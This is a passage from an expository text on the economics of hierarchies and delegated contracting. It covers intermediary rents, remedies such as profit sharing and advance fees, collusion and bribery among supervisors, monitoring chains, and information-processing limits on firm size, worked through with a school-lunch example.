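McAfee and McMillan concluded that a firm with a long hierarchy may not be viable in a competitive industry, because hierarchies need rents to function. A firm can't simply cut the rents in hard times, because its intermediaries would then let more deals fall through. The rents make it worthwhile for them to buy from a worker with higher costs.

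To see how competition would affect such a firm, suppose that each firm can sell one unit at the market price and must pay £9 for its premises. The worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. At a price of £60, an owner who deals directly with the worker does best to offer him £30. He accepts 30% of the time, and she makes £30 when he does, so she makes £9 on average, just enough to cover the premises.

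A rival with one intermediary also offers £30, but the intermediary offers the worker £15, so the worker accepts half as often. The rival earns £4.50 on average, half of what it needs to pay for its premises. With two intermediaries it would earn £2.25. To break even, a firm with one intermediary needs a price of about £85, and a firm with two needs £120. If enough firms can operate without intermediaries, they will keep the price near £60 and drive the others out.

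That argument assumes that firms with short hierarchies can make the same product. If every firm needs the same number of tiers, they all bear the same rents, and the market price rises until it covers them. Customers then pay more and buy less, but the long hierarchies survive. In this model, an intermediary contributes nothing, so adding one can only hurt. An intermediary who reduced costs or found better workers might earn back more than he took in rents.

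The model is also about depth, and a firm can grow with little or no added depth. If each manager can oversee ten people, a firm can grow from ten workers to a thousand by adding two tiers. A manager with many workers may also earn less rent from each. An agency with one caterer can blame a small delivery on her high costs, but an agency with a hundred caterers would find it hard to claim that nearly all of them had high costs, as long as their costs were independent. The school could therefore ask for a large total and pay nothing if the agency delivered less. If the price of flour raised all the caterers' costs together, the agency could again blame a small delivery on high costs.

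These gaps may explain why Mookherjee, who discusses McAfee and McMillan's result in his 2006 survey, wrote there that explicit models of organisational diseconomies of scale were "still awaited". He did think the theory suggested that costs grow with the size of the firm, especially where managers dislike risk or have limited liability. Whether they do in practice depends on the contracts. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that the right order of signing, together with enough monitoring of each party's contribution, can completely remove the extra losses from delegation.

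## Contract terms that stop rents from accumulating

Melumad and colleagues took advantage of the fact that an intermediary may not yet have learned anything about the worker when he signs with the principal. Mookherjee sets out what their result requires if a principal who delegates is to earn as much as one who contracts with everybody directly:

- The principal signs with the intermediary before he communicates or contracts with the worker, which is known as top-down contracting.
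- She sees the revenue, and also either what the intermediary pays the worker or how much of the work he does himself.
- The intermediary is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average earnings, and he has no limited liability, so a contract can leave him with a loss.

Melumad and colleagues considered an intermediary who also produces something, but the remedies are easier to follow when he produces nothing, as in the running example.

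### Selling the position in advance

In that example, where the worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the principal earns 1/12 on average from a direct contract, but only 1/24 through an intermediary with limited liability.

The principal can get back the full 1/12 by promising the intermediary the whole value of the output and charging him 1/12 before he speaks to the worker. He then offers the worker half the value, as she would have done if she dealt with him directly, and on average the intermediary just covers the fee.

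The intermediary now bears all the risk. He makes a net profit of at most 1/6, when the worker's cost is close to zero. But half the time the worker's cost is above 1/2, so nothing gets produced and the intermediary loses the whole fee, a loss that limited liability forbids. If there were several intermediaries, each could sell the position to the next for 1/12, and the one nearest the worker would bear all the risk.

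The fee also depends on top-down contracting. An intermediary who settled terms with the worker first would pay 1/12 only if the worker's cost was below about 0.30. The principal would then earn about 1/40 on average, less than she makes without a fee, and her best contract would again bring her 1/24. This condition is easy to break in practice, as when a builder collects quotes from his subcontractors before he bids for a job. Mookherjee doubts that a principal could easily prevent such conversations.

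A principal who can't charge the intermediary a fee has to leave her a rent. In *A Theory of Delegated Contracting*, Gick studies an intermediary with limited liability who receives a bonus only if production takes place. The principal gets her to offer the intended terms by paying her as much as she could have made by offering different ones. The school did the same when it paid the agency an extra £100 to keep the small package on offer.

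Thereze and Vaidya (2025) show in *Delegated Contracting* that a seller can leave sales to an intermediary without losing revenue if she can commit to a return policy.

### Sharing the profit

The principal does not need a fee if she can see both the revenue and what the intermediary pays the worker. She can cover that payment and give the intermediary 1% of the profit (revenue minus the payment). He earns the most when the profit is highest, so he chooses the terms she would have chosen. She keeps 99% of what a direct contract would have earned her, and could keep more by offering him a smaller share.

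The table gives average amounts in 384ths, as before.

| Arrangement | Principal | Intermediary | Worker | Lost | Intermediary's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | 32 | none | 16 | 16 | none |
| Intermediary, no remedy | 16 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Advance fee of 1/12 | 32 | 0 | 16 | 16 | −32 |
| Profit share of 1% | 31.7 | 0.3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Both remedies remove only the rent and output loss that the intermediary adds. The worker still keeps the rent he would earn under a direct contract, and that rent still reduces output.

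Profit sharing also works in a longer chain if each party can see the payments made by the tier below. With ten intermediaries who each take 1% of the profit that reaches them, the principal earns about 90% of what she would earn by contracting directly. Without any remedy, the same chain would leave her with less than 0.1% of that amount.

A share this small works only if dealing with the worker costs the intermediary almost nothing and the two don't collude. If the intermediary overpays the worker by £100, he loses only £1, so the worker could easily offset his loss with a kickback. The principal must also be able to see payments further down the chain, which might be easier among AI agents if payments can be verified cheaply.

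### When the intermediary does part of the work

A caterer who buys her bread from a baker has costs of her own, and a 1% share of the profit would not cover them. Mookherjee gives a more general contract, which a firm might use for a department that it runs as a profit centre. The principal covers what the intermediary pays to those below, and also pays her

t = γ(B − payments below) + β,

where B is the revenue, γ is her share of the profit, and β is a fixed amount, which is negative if she has to pay a fee. If her own cost is c per unit, the right share is

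γ = c/h(c),

where h(c) is her virtual cost. Since her virtual cost is normally higher than her true cost, γ is normally below 1.

The caterer receives only a fraction γ of any extra profit but bears the full cost of her work. She will therefore make another lunch only if it adds at least c/γ to the profit, which equals h(c). The school would use the same threshold if it dealt with her directly, because it counts her rent as a cost. Because she counts that rent as income, she would produce too much if she kept all the extra profit (γ = 1). Mookherjee suggests that this may explain why managers tend to build empires.

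In the earlier example, where each lunch needs one loaf and the caterer's and the baker's costs are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, γ is 1/2. Suppose both costs are 0.1. A caterer who kept all the profit would treat her own work as costing 0.1 and the baker's as costing 0.2, and would produce 0.7 units. With half the profit she produces 0.6, as she would if the school contracted directly with both of them. The school earns 1/96 on average, the same as from direct contracts, compared with 1/108 when the caterer spoke to the baker first and the school could not see what she paid him.

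No fixed payment is needed in this case, and the caterer never makes a loss. The school would lose nothing if she had limited liability or talked to the baker before signing. This is because her possible costs start at zero, which makes γ the same for every caterer. Suppose instead that her own cost is equally likely to be anything from £3 to £4 a lunch. Then γ is 1 if her cost is £3, 0.875 if it is £3.50 and 0.8 if it is £4. The school doesn't know her cost, so it has to offer a menu in which a larger share comes with a larger fee. A low-cost caterer takes the larger share because she expects to sell more lunches, but she may lose money if the baker turns out to be expensive. The school therefore needs her to sign before she hears from him and to bear any loss.

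The profit share also corrects the caterer's tendency to bake too much of the bread herself. In the earlier example, she baked a loaf for 30p because she expected to pay the baker 40p for it. With half the profit, paying him 40p costs her only 20p, so she buys the loaf.

If the school can't see what the caterer pays the baker but can see how many loaves she bakes herself, it can tax those loaves instead. The right tax is h(c) − c, which is 30p for this caterer if loaf costs are spread evenly between zero and £1. Each loaf she bakes then costs her 60p, and she buys from any baker who can make one for less than 30p. If the school could see neither, she would buy only from a baker who could make one for less than 15p.

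The right tax depends on the caterer's cost, so the contract needs a different rate for every cost she might report. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, point out that a contract with a limited number of clauses cannot include all these rates, so some of the loss from delegation remains. Suppose the school can set only two rates, 25p if she reports a cost below 50p and 75p otherwise. A caterer who can bake a loaf for 30p will buy from bakers with costs up to 27.5p, close to the ideal of 30p. One who can bake for 10p will buy from bakers with costs up to 17.5p, so the tax is too high for her.

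Observing the payments or the baking matters only if the caterer can replace some of the baker's work with her own. If every lunch needs exactly one of his loaves, she can't shift any work to herself, and the remaining danger is that she makes too many lunches. In a model by David Baron and David Besanko (1992), which Mookherjee describes, the principal deals with this by setting the quantity and leaving only the subcontracting to the intermediary. Mookherjee also reports Sergei Severinov's finding that further conditions apply when costs can take only a few separate values, as with the caterer whose lunches cost either £3 or £4.

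### Intermediaries who dislike risk

Even an intermediary who can afford a fee may be reluctant to risk the money. Suppose one unit of value is £12,000 in the earlier example of the intermediary who produces nothing, so the fee of 1/12 is £1,000. Half the time he loses the whole fee, at best he makes £2,000, and on average he breaks even. If he dislikes risk, he will not pay £1,000, so the principal cannot collect the full fee from him.

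The principal could charge the intermediary less, or she could take on some of his risk by keeping a small share of the output, which costs her little. Suppose she gives him 80% of the output's value instead of all of it. An intermediary who didn't mind risk would pay £640 for the position, and she would earn another £320 on average from the 20% she keeps. Her total falls by only £40, to £960, while the typical swing in his earnings shrinks by about a quarter.

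Larger cuts to the intermediary's share cost the principal more, because he passes on less to the worker, who then produces less. If the intermediary gets half the value, the principal can make at most £750. If he refuses to take any risk, he will pay no fee, and she will earn £500, the same as when he has limited liability.

Faure-Grimaud and Martimort study this kind of intermediary. In his 2006 survey, Mookherjee compares the principal's difficulty to the usual trade-off between insuring an employee and motivating him. An intermediary who bears all the risk wants the principal to pay him for it, but one who bears none has no reason to care about her profit when he sets the worker's terms.

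A principal who can see the payments lower in the hierarchy can avoid most of this by giving an intermediary who does none of the work a 1% share, which carries very little risk. She has less freedom with a caterer who does part of the work, because the caterer will make the right decisions only if her share, γ, equals c/h(c). Reducing γ to protect the caterer from the baker's costs would lead the caterer to produce too little.

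Mookherjee thinks managers in firms are likely to be risk-averse and to have limited liability. In his view the result applies, "if at all", to fields such as defence procurement and health care, where a government contracts with large corporations that have plenty of money and easy access to more. The result therefore leaves out most of the hierarchies that Coase and Williamson were trying to explain, but it covers some long chains of contracts between firms, as long as the firms in the middle can absorb a loss.

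### Any number of tiers

Depth creates no incentive losses if the conditions hold at every link. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (2001) proved in *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* that the principal of a hierarchy with many tiers and branches then earns as much as she would by contracting with everyone in it herself.

Suppose the baker buys his flour from a miller, whose cost is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone talks to the tier below before signing with the tier above, and nobody can see the payments further down, the school's virtual cost for a lunch is

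(4/3)c₁ + 2c₂ + 4c₃,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the caterer, the baker and the miller. With direct contracts it is 2c₁ + 2c₂ + 2c₃. The miller's cost counts for twice as much as it should because it passes through two intermediaries. The school earns a quarter less than it would from direct contracts. With only the caterer and the baker it earned a ninth less, and adding a farmer below the miller would raise the loss to 39%. Under the terms that Mookherjee and Reichelstein propose, the loss is zero for all these chains. All the suppliers still earn rents on their own costs, but nobody earns a rent on what they know about someone else's.

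Their scheme has three stages. First, the parties sign contracts from the top of the hierarchy down. The caterer signs with the school and commits to a profit target before she makes the baker an offer, and the baker signs with her and commits to his own target before he makes the miller one. Second, they report costs from the bottom up. The miller reports his cost to the baker, who works out the cost of a loaf and reports that one figure to the caterer. She then works out the cost of a lunch and reports only that to the school. Third, the school orders lunches, the caterer orders the bread she needs, and the baker orders the flour he needs.

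Everyone who manages others receives a fixed amount plus a share of their own department's profit. That profit is the value of the department's output to the manager above, minus the payments to the departments below. With several branches, a department's orders and pay also depend on the costs that other branches report, which coordinates production across the firm. A manager still doesn't need to guess what people in other branches will do, because her best strategy is the same whatever they do.

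Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Budgeting and Hierarchical Control*, describe a version that looks much like ordinary corporate budgeting. Each manager receives a budget for a task and divides the work and the money among her subordinates, who do the same for theirs. The firm judges each department by the difference between its budget and what it spent.

The scheme also requires the hierarchy to match the technology. Each department must make something that the tier above can use as a single input, at a unit cost that doesn't vary with quantity. The manager above then needs only one figure from the department, its unit cost. For example, a firm that only makes sandwiches can have a bread department with several bakeries and a fillings department with several kitchens. If the firm also makes cakes, a baking department that serves both products would have to report two costs, one for bread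 and one for sponge. The firm then does better with separate sandwich and cake divisions, each with its own bakery.

Like Calvo and Wellisz, Mookherjee and Reichelstein find an arrangement that works at one link and repeat it at every tier, but theirs requires stricter conditions at each link. Some of the loss may return if even one intermediary already knows the costs below or can't afford to lose money. Mookherjee presents the result as a benchmark for when a hierarchy can grow without incentive problems making it less efficient.

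### Hidden effort and what each tier passes up

In all these contracts the hidden information is about costs, but people in a hierarchy can also hide how hard they work. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (Hubert, 2020) studies a principal who hires a manager, who in turn hires several workers. The manager and the workers each have their own task, and all of them dislike risk. Each person's effort determines how fast their output grows on average, but output also varies randomly. The manager can see each worker's output but not their effort. The principal sees only the net benefit, which is everyone's combined output minus what the manager pays the workers.

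Jaeyoung Sung (2015) analysed this hierarchy over a single period, with contracts that give each person a fixed amount plus a share of the result. He argued that this simplification lost nothing, as long as the results were read as describing a continuous process. Hubert finds that the simplification does lose something in the contract between the principal and the manager.

For example, suppose a worker's daily output typically varies by £100 around its average. If the manager gives him 30% of his output, his pay varies by £30 and the net benefit by £70. If the manager gives him 50%, the net benefit varies by £50. The manager therefore affects how much the net benefit fluctuates, even though the workers' effort affects only the averages. A principal who tracks the net benefit daily can measure these fluctuations and learn something about contracts that she never sees. She could not do this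 in a one-period model, where she sees only one number. Hubert shows that the best contract for the manager depends on both the size of the fluctuations and the final result, and takes this as an argument for paying managers in stock options.

Earlier continuous-time models gave the principal more information. Hubert lists three, including one of an investor, a partner and a fund manager, and says that they all assume everyone in the hierarchy observes the same output. In her own model, each tier passes up only a net figure, which keeps the principal's problem manageable. A principal with m managers directly below her has to track m quantities and choose 2m, however many people work further down. This makes the optimal contracts for a large hierarchy much easier to compute, but anyone whose pay depends on noisy results still has to be paid extra for bearing the risk.

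## How collusion between tiers defeats the remedies

Under profit sharing, an intermediary bears only a fraction of what she pays the tier below. Suppose a caterer who receives half the profit agrees with her baker to add £100 to his bill. The school pays the extra £100, and the caterer's share of the profit falls by £50. If the baker secretly gives her £75, each of them gains £25 and the school loses £50. Mookherjee describes this as padding costs in exchange for kickbacks.

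A small share of the profit protects an intermediary from risk, but it also makes kickbacks worthwhile. Each extra £100 of padding is as profitable as the last, so the contract sets no limit on it. The school could remove the temptation by giving the caterer all the profit, because she would then lose £100 for every £100 she added. But she would also make too many lunches, and the school could earn money only by charging her a fee.

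The school could instead tax the loaves that the caterer bakes herself. She would then pay the baker out of her own pocket, so she would have no reason to inflate his bill. But she could avoid the tax by baking the bread and having him deliver it as his own. If the tax is 30p a loaf, they would have 30p to share on each one.

Dealing with everyone directly doesn't prevent collusion either. Suppose the school asks two bakers for sealed bids, buys from the cheaper one and pays him the other's price. Mookherjee notes that such an auction is the principal's best arrangement when similar suppliers compete honestly. If a loaf costs one baker 20p to make and the other 30p, the school pays 30p. But if the second baker agrees to ask for £1, the school pays £1 and the bakers share the extra 70p.

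### A supervisor who can hide evidence

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly. In 1986, Jean Tirole asked what happens if they take bribes. In his model, which Mookherjee sets out, a worker produces θ + a, where a is his effort and θ depends on whether conditions are good or bad. The worker can see the conditions, but the principal can't. When conditions are good, he could slack off and claim they were bad, so the principal has to leave him a rent to get him to work hard. She can hire a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of the conditions. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it.

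The school's lunches work the same way, with the caterer's cost in place of the conditions. As before, the school offers the caterer £700 for 200 lunches or £400 for 100, which leaves her a rent of £100 if each lunch costs her £3. The school then hires an inspector, who finds her invoices half the time, whatever her costs.

If he is honest, the school gains whether the invoices show a cost of £3 or £4 a lunch. At £3, it can order 200 lunches for £600 and pay no rent. At £4, it can safely order 200 lunches for £800, because a £3 caterer could not have produced those invoices. If he finds nothing, the school offers the usual two packages.

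But a £3 caterer loses £100 when the inspector hands over her invoices, so she will pay him up to £100 to say that he found nothing. If he earns a fixed salary, he gains from any bribe. Tirole assumes that the two can rely on each other to keep the bargain, and that the caterer knows what the inspector has found. They then act to maximize their joint income, so the school learns about low costs only if telling it doesn't reduce that income.

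The school can therefore pay the inspector £100 whenever he produces invoices showing a cost of £3, which the caterer can't outbid. Economists call such a contract collusion-proof, meaning that nobody under it gains from a bribe. Tirole showed, by an argument similar to the revelation principle, that no other kind of contract is better for the principal.

The cost to the school depends on the inspector's attitude to risk. He will earn the reward a quarter of the time, so it is worth £25 to him on average. Suppose he would do the job for £30. If he cares only about his average earnings, the school can cut his salary to £5 and add the reward, so preventing bribery costs it nothing. If he dislikes risk, he will want more than £30 on average to make up for the uncertainty. If he insists on at least £30 whatever he finds, the school has to pay the whole reward on top of a £30 salary.

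The school can reduce the reward by making the small package smaller. The caterer's rent, and therefore the largest bribe she would pay, is £1 for every lunch in that package. With an honest inspector, each of those lunches still has a virtual cost of £5. If the inspector will take no risk, his reward adds another £1, bringing the virtual cost to £6. A school that values a lunch at £5.50 would then drop the small package, and a £4 caterer would get no order unless the inspector found her invoices.

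The possibility of bribery therefore raises the virtual cost much as an extra tier does, even in years when nobody pays a bribe. The principal loses profit because he rewards the supervisor and because the worker produces less. Mookherjee points out that even the most cautious supervisor is worth hiring if he costs nothing to employ, because he can still prove that conditions were bad, which the worker has no wish to hide.

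The model does not explain why two people who are breaking the rules would trust each other. Mookherjee says the usual justification is that they have a long relationship, though he calls this "handwaving". That justification still suggests that a principal should rotate supervisors. In the model in Marinovic and Szydlowski's *Monitoring with career concerns*, long-serving monitors take bribes to hide evidence, and term limits give the people they watch less reason to shirk.

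### Whether delegation resists collusion better

Delegation might cope better with collusion than direct contracting, since it already lets the parties make their own deals. Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Collusion and Delegation*, found some support for this. In their model, a principal needs equal amounts of two inputs from two suppliers, each with either high or low costs. However, if she can communicate freely with both, collusion does not harm her under direct contracting, and delegating to one of them is never better.

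Delegation can help control collusion when limits on communication force the principal to offer both suppliers the same terms, perhaps because she can keep track only of the total of their reported costs. Controlling collusion requires treating the suppliers differently, and delegation does this by putting one in charge of the other.

Mookherjee questions how their model handles bargaining. When the suppliers collude under direct contracting, they give equal weight to each other's earnings, but under delegation the supplier in charge makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If both belonged to a trade association with rules about fair shares, they might divide the gains the same way under either arrangement. If the bargaining is the same, the principal can copy delegation by giving the second supplier a contract that assigns no work and pays nothing, so delegation can't do better than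 direct contracting and may do worse.

It may do worse because a direct contract gives the worker something to fall back on. In the earlier chain, the agency did best by offering the caterer £600 for 200 lunches and nothing else. If the school has also promised to buy 100 lunches from her for £400, a caterer whose lunches cost her £3 each will refuse the agency's offer, because she can make £100 without it. The agency has to offer her better terms, so fewer worthwhile orders are lost.

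Dilip Mookherjee and Masatoshi Tsumagari (2004) found this effect in a model where suppliers' costs can take any value in a range. The suppliers can collude over whether to take part as well as over what to report. Delegating to one of the suppliers is always worse than contracting with both. Delegating to a manager who knows the suppliers' costs but produces nothing himself is worse if the inputs are close substitutes, since he ends the competition between the suppliers. It can be better if the inputs complement each other, like bread and fillings. In that case a supplier who exaggerates his costs reduces the other's orders too, and a manager who buys from both takes this into account. These arrangements rank the same way with or without collusion.

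Other results depend on how much the supervisor knows. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, delegation and supervision with soft information*, studied a supervisor who knows more about a worker's cost than the principal does, but isn't certain of it. According to Mookherjee, their model has two possible costs and two possible signals, and they find that delegating to the supervisor is as good as contracting with both people. Gorkem Celik (2009) allows three costs, and his supervisor can only narrow them down. For example, he might know that a lunch costs either £3 or £4, and not £5. Delegation is then strictly worse than contracting with both. Mookherjee attributes Celik's result to the worker's weaker bargaining position, but finds it hard to say simply why delegation isn't also worse with two costs.

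In both models, the worker and the supervisor must decide whether to take part before they can talk to each other, and under direct contracting they always accept. Alberto Motta (2009) drops the assumption that they always accept. He lets the principal offer the worker a kind of amnesty, in which the worker can choose terms that remove the supervisor. For instance, a caterer might admit to low costs at the start, and the school would then not send an inspector. With this option, direct contracting can defeat collusion completely, but delegation still cannot.

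Motta's result favours direct contracting, but it requires that the worker and supervisor can't agree in advance on which option the worker will choose. People who work together every day probably can make such an agreement. Mookherjee concluded that "the dust is yet to settle" on how to model collusion.

### Supervisors who check one another

A firm can make bribery harder by comparing reports from different people. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée (1993) extended Tirole's model by adding outside auditors who check the reports of internal ones. The same idea works for the school if it sends two inspectors who always find the same invoices. It can promise £100 to either inspector for producing invoices that the other has hidden. The caterer would have to pay each of them £100 to protect a rent of £100, so she doesn't try. Both inspectors report what they find, and the school never pays the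 reward. The scheme fails if all three can make a binding agreement, because they could then hide the invoices and share the £100 rent.

Whether comparison keeps working as a firm grows depends on the direction of growth. In an example by Datta (1996), which Mookherjee describes, the firm can grow only by adding tiers. Contradictions between audit reports at successive tiers deter collusion, but they become less likely as the firm grows. To deter people from sharing a gain of £100, the firm needs a fine of £1,000 if it catches one case in ten, and £10,000 if it catches one in a hundred. Few employees could pay the larger fine, so collusion limits the firm's size.

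In Tsumagari's 1999 model, neighbouring supervisors have overlapping duties, and the firm can add more supervisors to a tier without making any comparison of their reports less reliable. Collusion therefore does not limit the firm's size in this model. Mookherjee thinks collusion probably helps to explain why large organisations are less productive and why middle managers earn large rents, but he found no workable model that derives a firm's size and structure from collusion.

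### Rewards that grow along a chain

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, makes a stronger claim about chains in which each monitor checks only the one before. The first monitor investigates a suspect and can accuse him. A second monitor investigates whether the accusation had a basis, a third investigates the second, and so on. Investigating costs money and sometimes misses a lie. A monitor who catches his predecessor lying can take a bribe to keep quiet.

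To prevent bribery, a monitor's reward for exposing a lie must be at least as large as the fine the liar would avoid. But a large reward tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. Because the next monitor won't catch every false accusation, the fine for making one must be larger than the reward to deter it. The next monitor's reward must then match this larger fine.

Suppose each monitor investigates honestly half the time, and catches 80% of false accusations when he does. The other half of the time he accuses his predecessor regardless. Someone who makes a false accusation then faces a fine 90% of the time, so if the reward for an accusation is £100, the fine must be at least £111 to deter false ones. The next reward must also be at least £111. The reward must reach at least £287 after ten links and £823 after twenty. If monitors instead drop the case when they don't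 investigate, each reward must be at least two and a half times the one before.

Strulovici proves that if rewards have any ceiling, no monitor in the chain will investigate honestly, not even the first. He takes this as a sign that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. His chain has no last monitor. A principal who took no bribes could end it, but rewards would still have to rise from link to link until it reached her. He also accepts that putting two or more monitors at each stage could make collusion harder.

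### The best order for a chain of monitors

If nobody takes bribes, the cost of a chain of monitors need not compound. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, study a principal who leads a team of specialists, such as engineers working on different parts of a software system. They model the tasks as points on a line, with the principal's expertise at one end. Each task has one of two answers, such as whether a component is faulty, and nearby tasks are more likely to have the same answer. An engineer learns the answer to her task if she works and can only guess if she shirks.

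The principal can't see the answers to the engineers' tasks, so she pays an engineer a bonus for agreeing with someone who works on a similar task. If the tasks are a distance d apart, the probability that two honest reports agree is

½ + ½e^(−λd),

where λ measures how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A guess agrees half the time. If effort costs the engineer g, the bonus must therefore be at least 2g·e^(λd) to make working worthwhile, and her average pay is

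g(1 + e^(λd)).

The principal wants a contract under which no engineer gains by shirking, even one who doubts that all of her colleagues will work. The cheapest such contract is a chain of checks. The principal checks the engineer whose task is closest to the principal's own expertise. That engineer then has a reason to work, so her report is a reliable check on the next engineer, and so on to the farthest task. Checking in both directions would cost less if everyone worked, but an engineer who expected her colleagues to shirk might then shirk too.

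The total cost is the sum of the links' costs, and each link's cost depends only on the distance between neighbours. Suppose four engineers work at distances of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 from the principal, λ is 2, and effort costs £100. If the principal checks all of them herself, the nearest earns £265 on average and the farthest £839. In a chain, each earns £265. Another engineer at the same spacing would also cost £265, however long the chain already is, whereas in McAfee and McMillan's chains each link multiplies the cost.

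Adding a person to a chain can make it cheaper. An engineer at distance 1 costs £839 if the principal checks her directly, but placing a second engineer halfway between them lowers the total for both engineers to £744. When Ichihashi and colleagues also let the principal choose the tasks, she places a larger team closer together, provided effort isn't too expensive. Each engineer then earns less, and the last one works farther from the principal's expertise. Pay never falls below twice the cost of effort, because someone who guesses is right half the time.

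They leave collusion out, but warn that an engineer might bribe the colleague who evaluates her. Suppose each of the same four engineers reports before the person who checks her, so that she can't copy the answer. If their reports disagree, she loses a bonus of £330. Her checker could change his report to match hers, but this would reduce his chance of agreeing with the person above him from about 80% to 20%, costing him £200 on average. Any bribe between £200 and £330 leaves them both better off.

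To prevent collusion, the principal must raise the checker's bonus to £544. The checker then has more reason to bribe the person who checks him, so that person's bonus must rise to £896. The engineer nearest the principal needs a bonus of £1,478. The table gives each engineer's average pay, with totals rounded to the nearest £10.

| Arrangement | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
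| Principal checks everyone | £265 | £372 | £548 | £839 | £2,020 |
| Chain, no bribes possible | £265 | £265 | £265 | £265 | £1,060 |
| Chain with bonuses that prevent bribes | £1,187 | £720 | £437 | £265 | £2,610 |

Without bribes, the chain costs about half as much as having the principal check everyone. When she has to prevent bribes, the bonus rises by 65% at each link towards the top, and the chain costs more than having her check everyone.

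Secret task assignments might make collusion harder, because an engineer who doesn't know who is checking her would find it hard to bribe that person. Ichihashi and colleagues show that a principal who assigns tasks randomly and privately can spread her engineers widely and still keep their pay close to the minimum, because none of them can rule out that a colleague has the same task. The scheme relies on rare, very large bonuses, so the principal needs enough cash to pay them. It fails if the engineers share equipment or a laboratory and can see what the others are doing.

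## What an extra tier must add to pay for itself

The revelation principle implies that a school that could write any contract and read any report would lose nothing by dealing with every caterer, baker and miller itself. But any real principal has limited time to read reports and often has to act before she has heard everything. An extra tier can therefore be worth its rents if it does work that she cannot do or would do more slowly.

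### When the principal can take only short reports

In 1992, Melumad and colleagues compared delegation with direct contracting when each person can choose from only a few messages. Mookherjee gives several reasons for such a limit. A specialist and her boss may lack the vocabulary to discuss everything the specialist knows, or the boss may face a deadline. Under such a limit, a supplier whose cost could be any number has to report it as one of a few categories.

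As before, each lunch needs one loaf, and the caterer's and the baker's costs are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The units of money are set so that the school earns £360 on average when both report their exact costs. If each can answer only yes or no, the school does best by offering each a price of 0.25 per unit for an order of 0.5 units. It gets lunches only when both accept, which happens one time in 16, and its average profit falls to £270.

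The school could instead give the caterer half the profit that remains after she pays the baker, and let her decide how many lunches to make. The baker still answers only yes or no, but the caterer knows her own cost. When that cost is low, she makes more lunches and offers the baker a better price. The school now earns £320.

Melumad and colleagues call this improvement a flexibility gain. They weigh it against the control loss from delegation, which here comes from the caterer's tendency to buy too little from the baker. They found that the gain exceeds the loss under any finite limit on messages, provided the conditions for delegating without loss hold, such as top-down contracting and no collusion.

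Their 1997 paper instead limits the contract, which it treats as a list of "if..., then..." clauses that lawyers have to write and a court may have to interpret. Some control loss then remains, but under the same conditions the flexibility gain is always larger. If the principal sees only the total output, the loss can exceed the gain.

When those conditions fail, better communication weakens the case for delegation. If the caterer talks to the baker before signing and the school can't see her payments, delegating to her brings the school £320, even if she and the baker tell each other everything. The school can earn at least £337 by dealing with both directly, provided it can handle four possible reports from each supplier.

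Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom objected that a contract can cover endless contingencies cheaply if it uses a simple formula, such as linking pay to inflation. The caterer's half of the profit is such a formula. Melumad and colleagues reply that many contracts depend on factors such as quality and the state of technology, which no simple formula captures.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari raise a more serious objection in *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication* (2008). They point out that some earlier comparisons, including the one from 1992, implicitly allowed more communication under delegation. In the example, the baker can infer something about the caterer's cost from the price she offers, so she is sending him more than a yes or no. If she always had to offer him 0.25, the school would earn £304. It could earn the same amount by contracting with both suppliers itself, paying the baker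 0.25 and letting the caterer choose the number of lunches. About two-thirds of the original £50 gain therefore comes from letting her decide how much to make, and the rest from the extra communication.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove a general version of this. If both arrangements allow similar communication, delegating the contracts is never better than contracting with everyone directly, but letting producers make production decisions is better than giving them targets. They see this combination of direct contracting and delegated production in large Japanese firms. However, they assume that the principal can check the record of messages afterwards and has unlimited ability to compute. They accept that delegating the contracts might be better otherwise.

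### Sharing the work of processing information

Another group of theories leaves out incentives and focuses on how quickly an organisation can process information. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He measures efficiency by the number of managers and the time the firm takes to act on what it learns.

Suppose a firm must add 1,024 sales figures, and each addition takes a minute. One person needs 1,023 minutes. If 32 clerks each add 32 figures and a manager then adds their subtotals, the job takes 62 minutes. If 512 clerks add the figures in pairs, and the results are added in pairs until one total remains, it takes ten minutes. Extra tiers save time because people can work in parallel, but nobody can add two subtotals before both are ready.

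That remaining delay can limit the size of a firm. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) considers a firm that has to forecast total demand from many sales offices. If the firm formed by merging smaller ones, each division could forecast its own sales as quickly as before. But to set a single level of output, someone has to combine the forecasts, and by then they are older than the ones the small firms used. Size also has advantages, because random changes in different markets partly cancel out and news from one market may help predict another. Under some of the paper's assumptions, these advantages outweigh the delay, and a larger firm always has lower average costs.

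Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a preliminary paper, puts a price on a tier. Each office divides resources among s subordinates, and the value of its decisions is

σ²(s − 1)·b^L,

where σ² measures how much conditions vary, L is the age of the office's information, and b is a number below 1 that measures how well old information predicts the present.

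For example, let σ² be £100 and b be 0.9. Information ages by one day at each tier of offices it passes through, and by another day each time the number of shops it covers doubles. A single office in charge of 64 shops uses seven-day-old information, and its decisions are worth £3,013. If eight regional offices each run eight shops, they use four-day-old information, and their decisions are together worth £3,674. The head office now only divides resources among the regions. Doing this with eight-day-old information adds £301, so the new tier raises the total by £962.

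The new tier also creates more work, because the head office has to deal with eight regional offices on top of the work on the 64 shops. With b at 0.9, the tier adds £301 before the cost of this extra work. If managers' time costs £30 per subordinate, the extra work costs £240 and the tier is worth having. If their time costs £50 per subordinate, the extra work costs £400 and the eight regions would do better as separate firms. If conditions changed more slowly, with b at 0.99, the tier would add only £153, so the firm should do without it even at £30 per subordinate.

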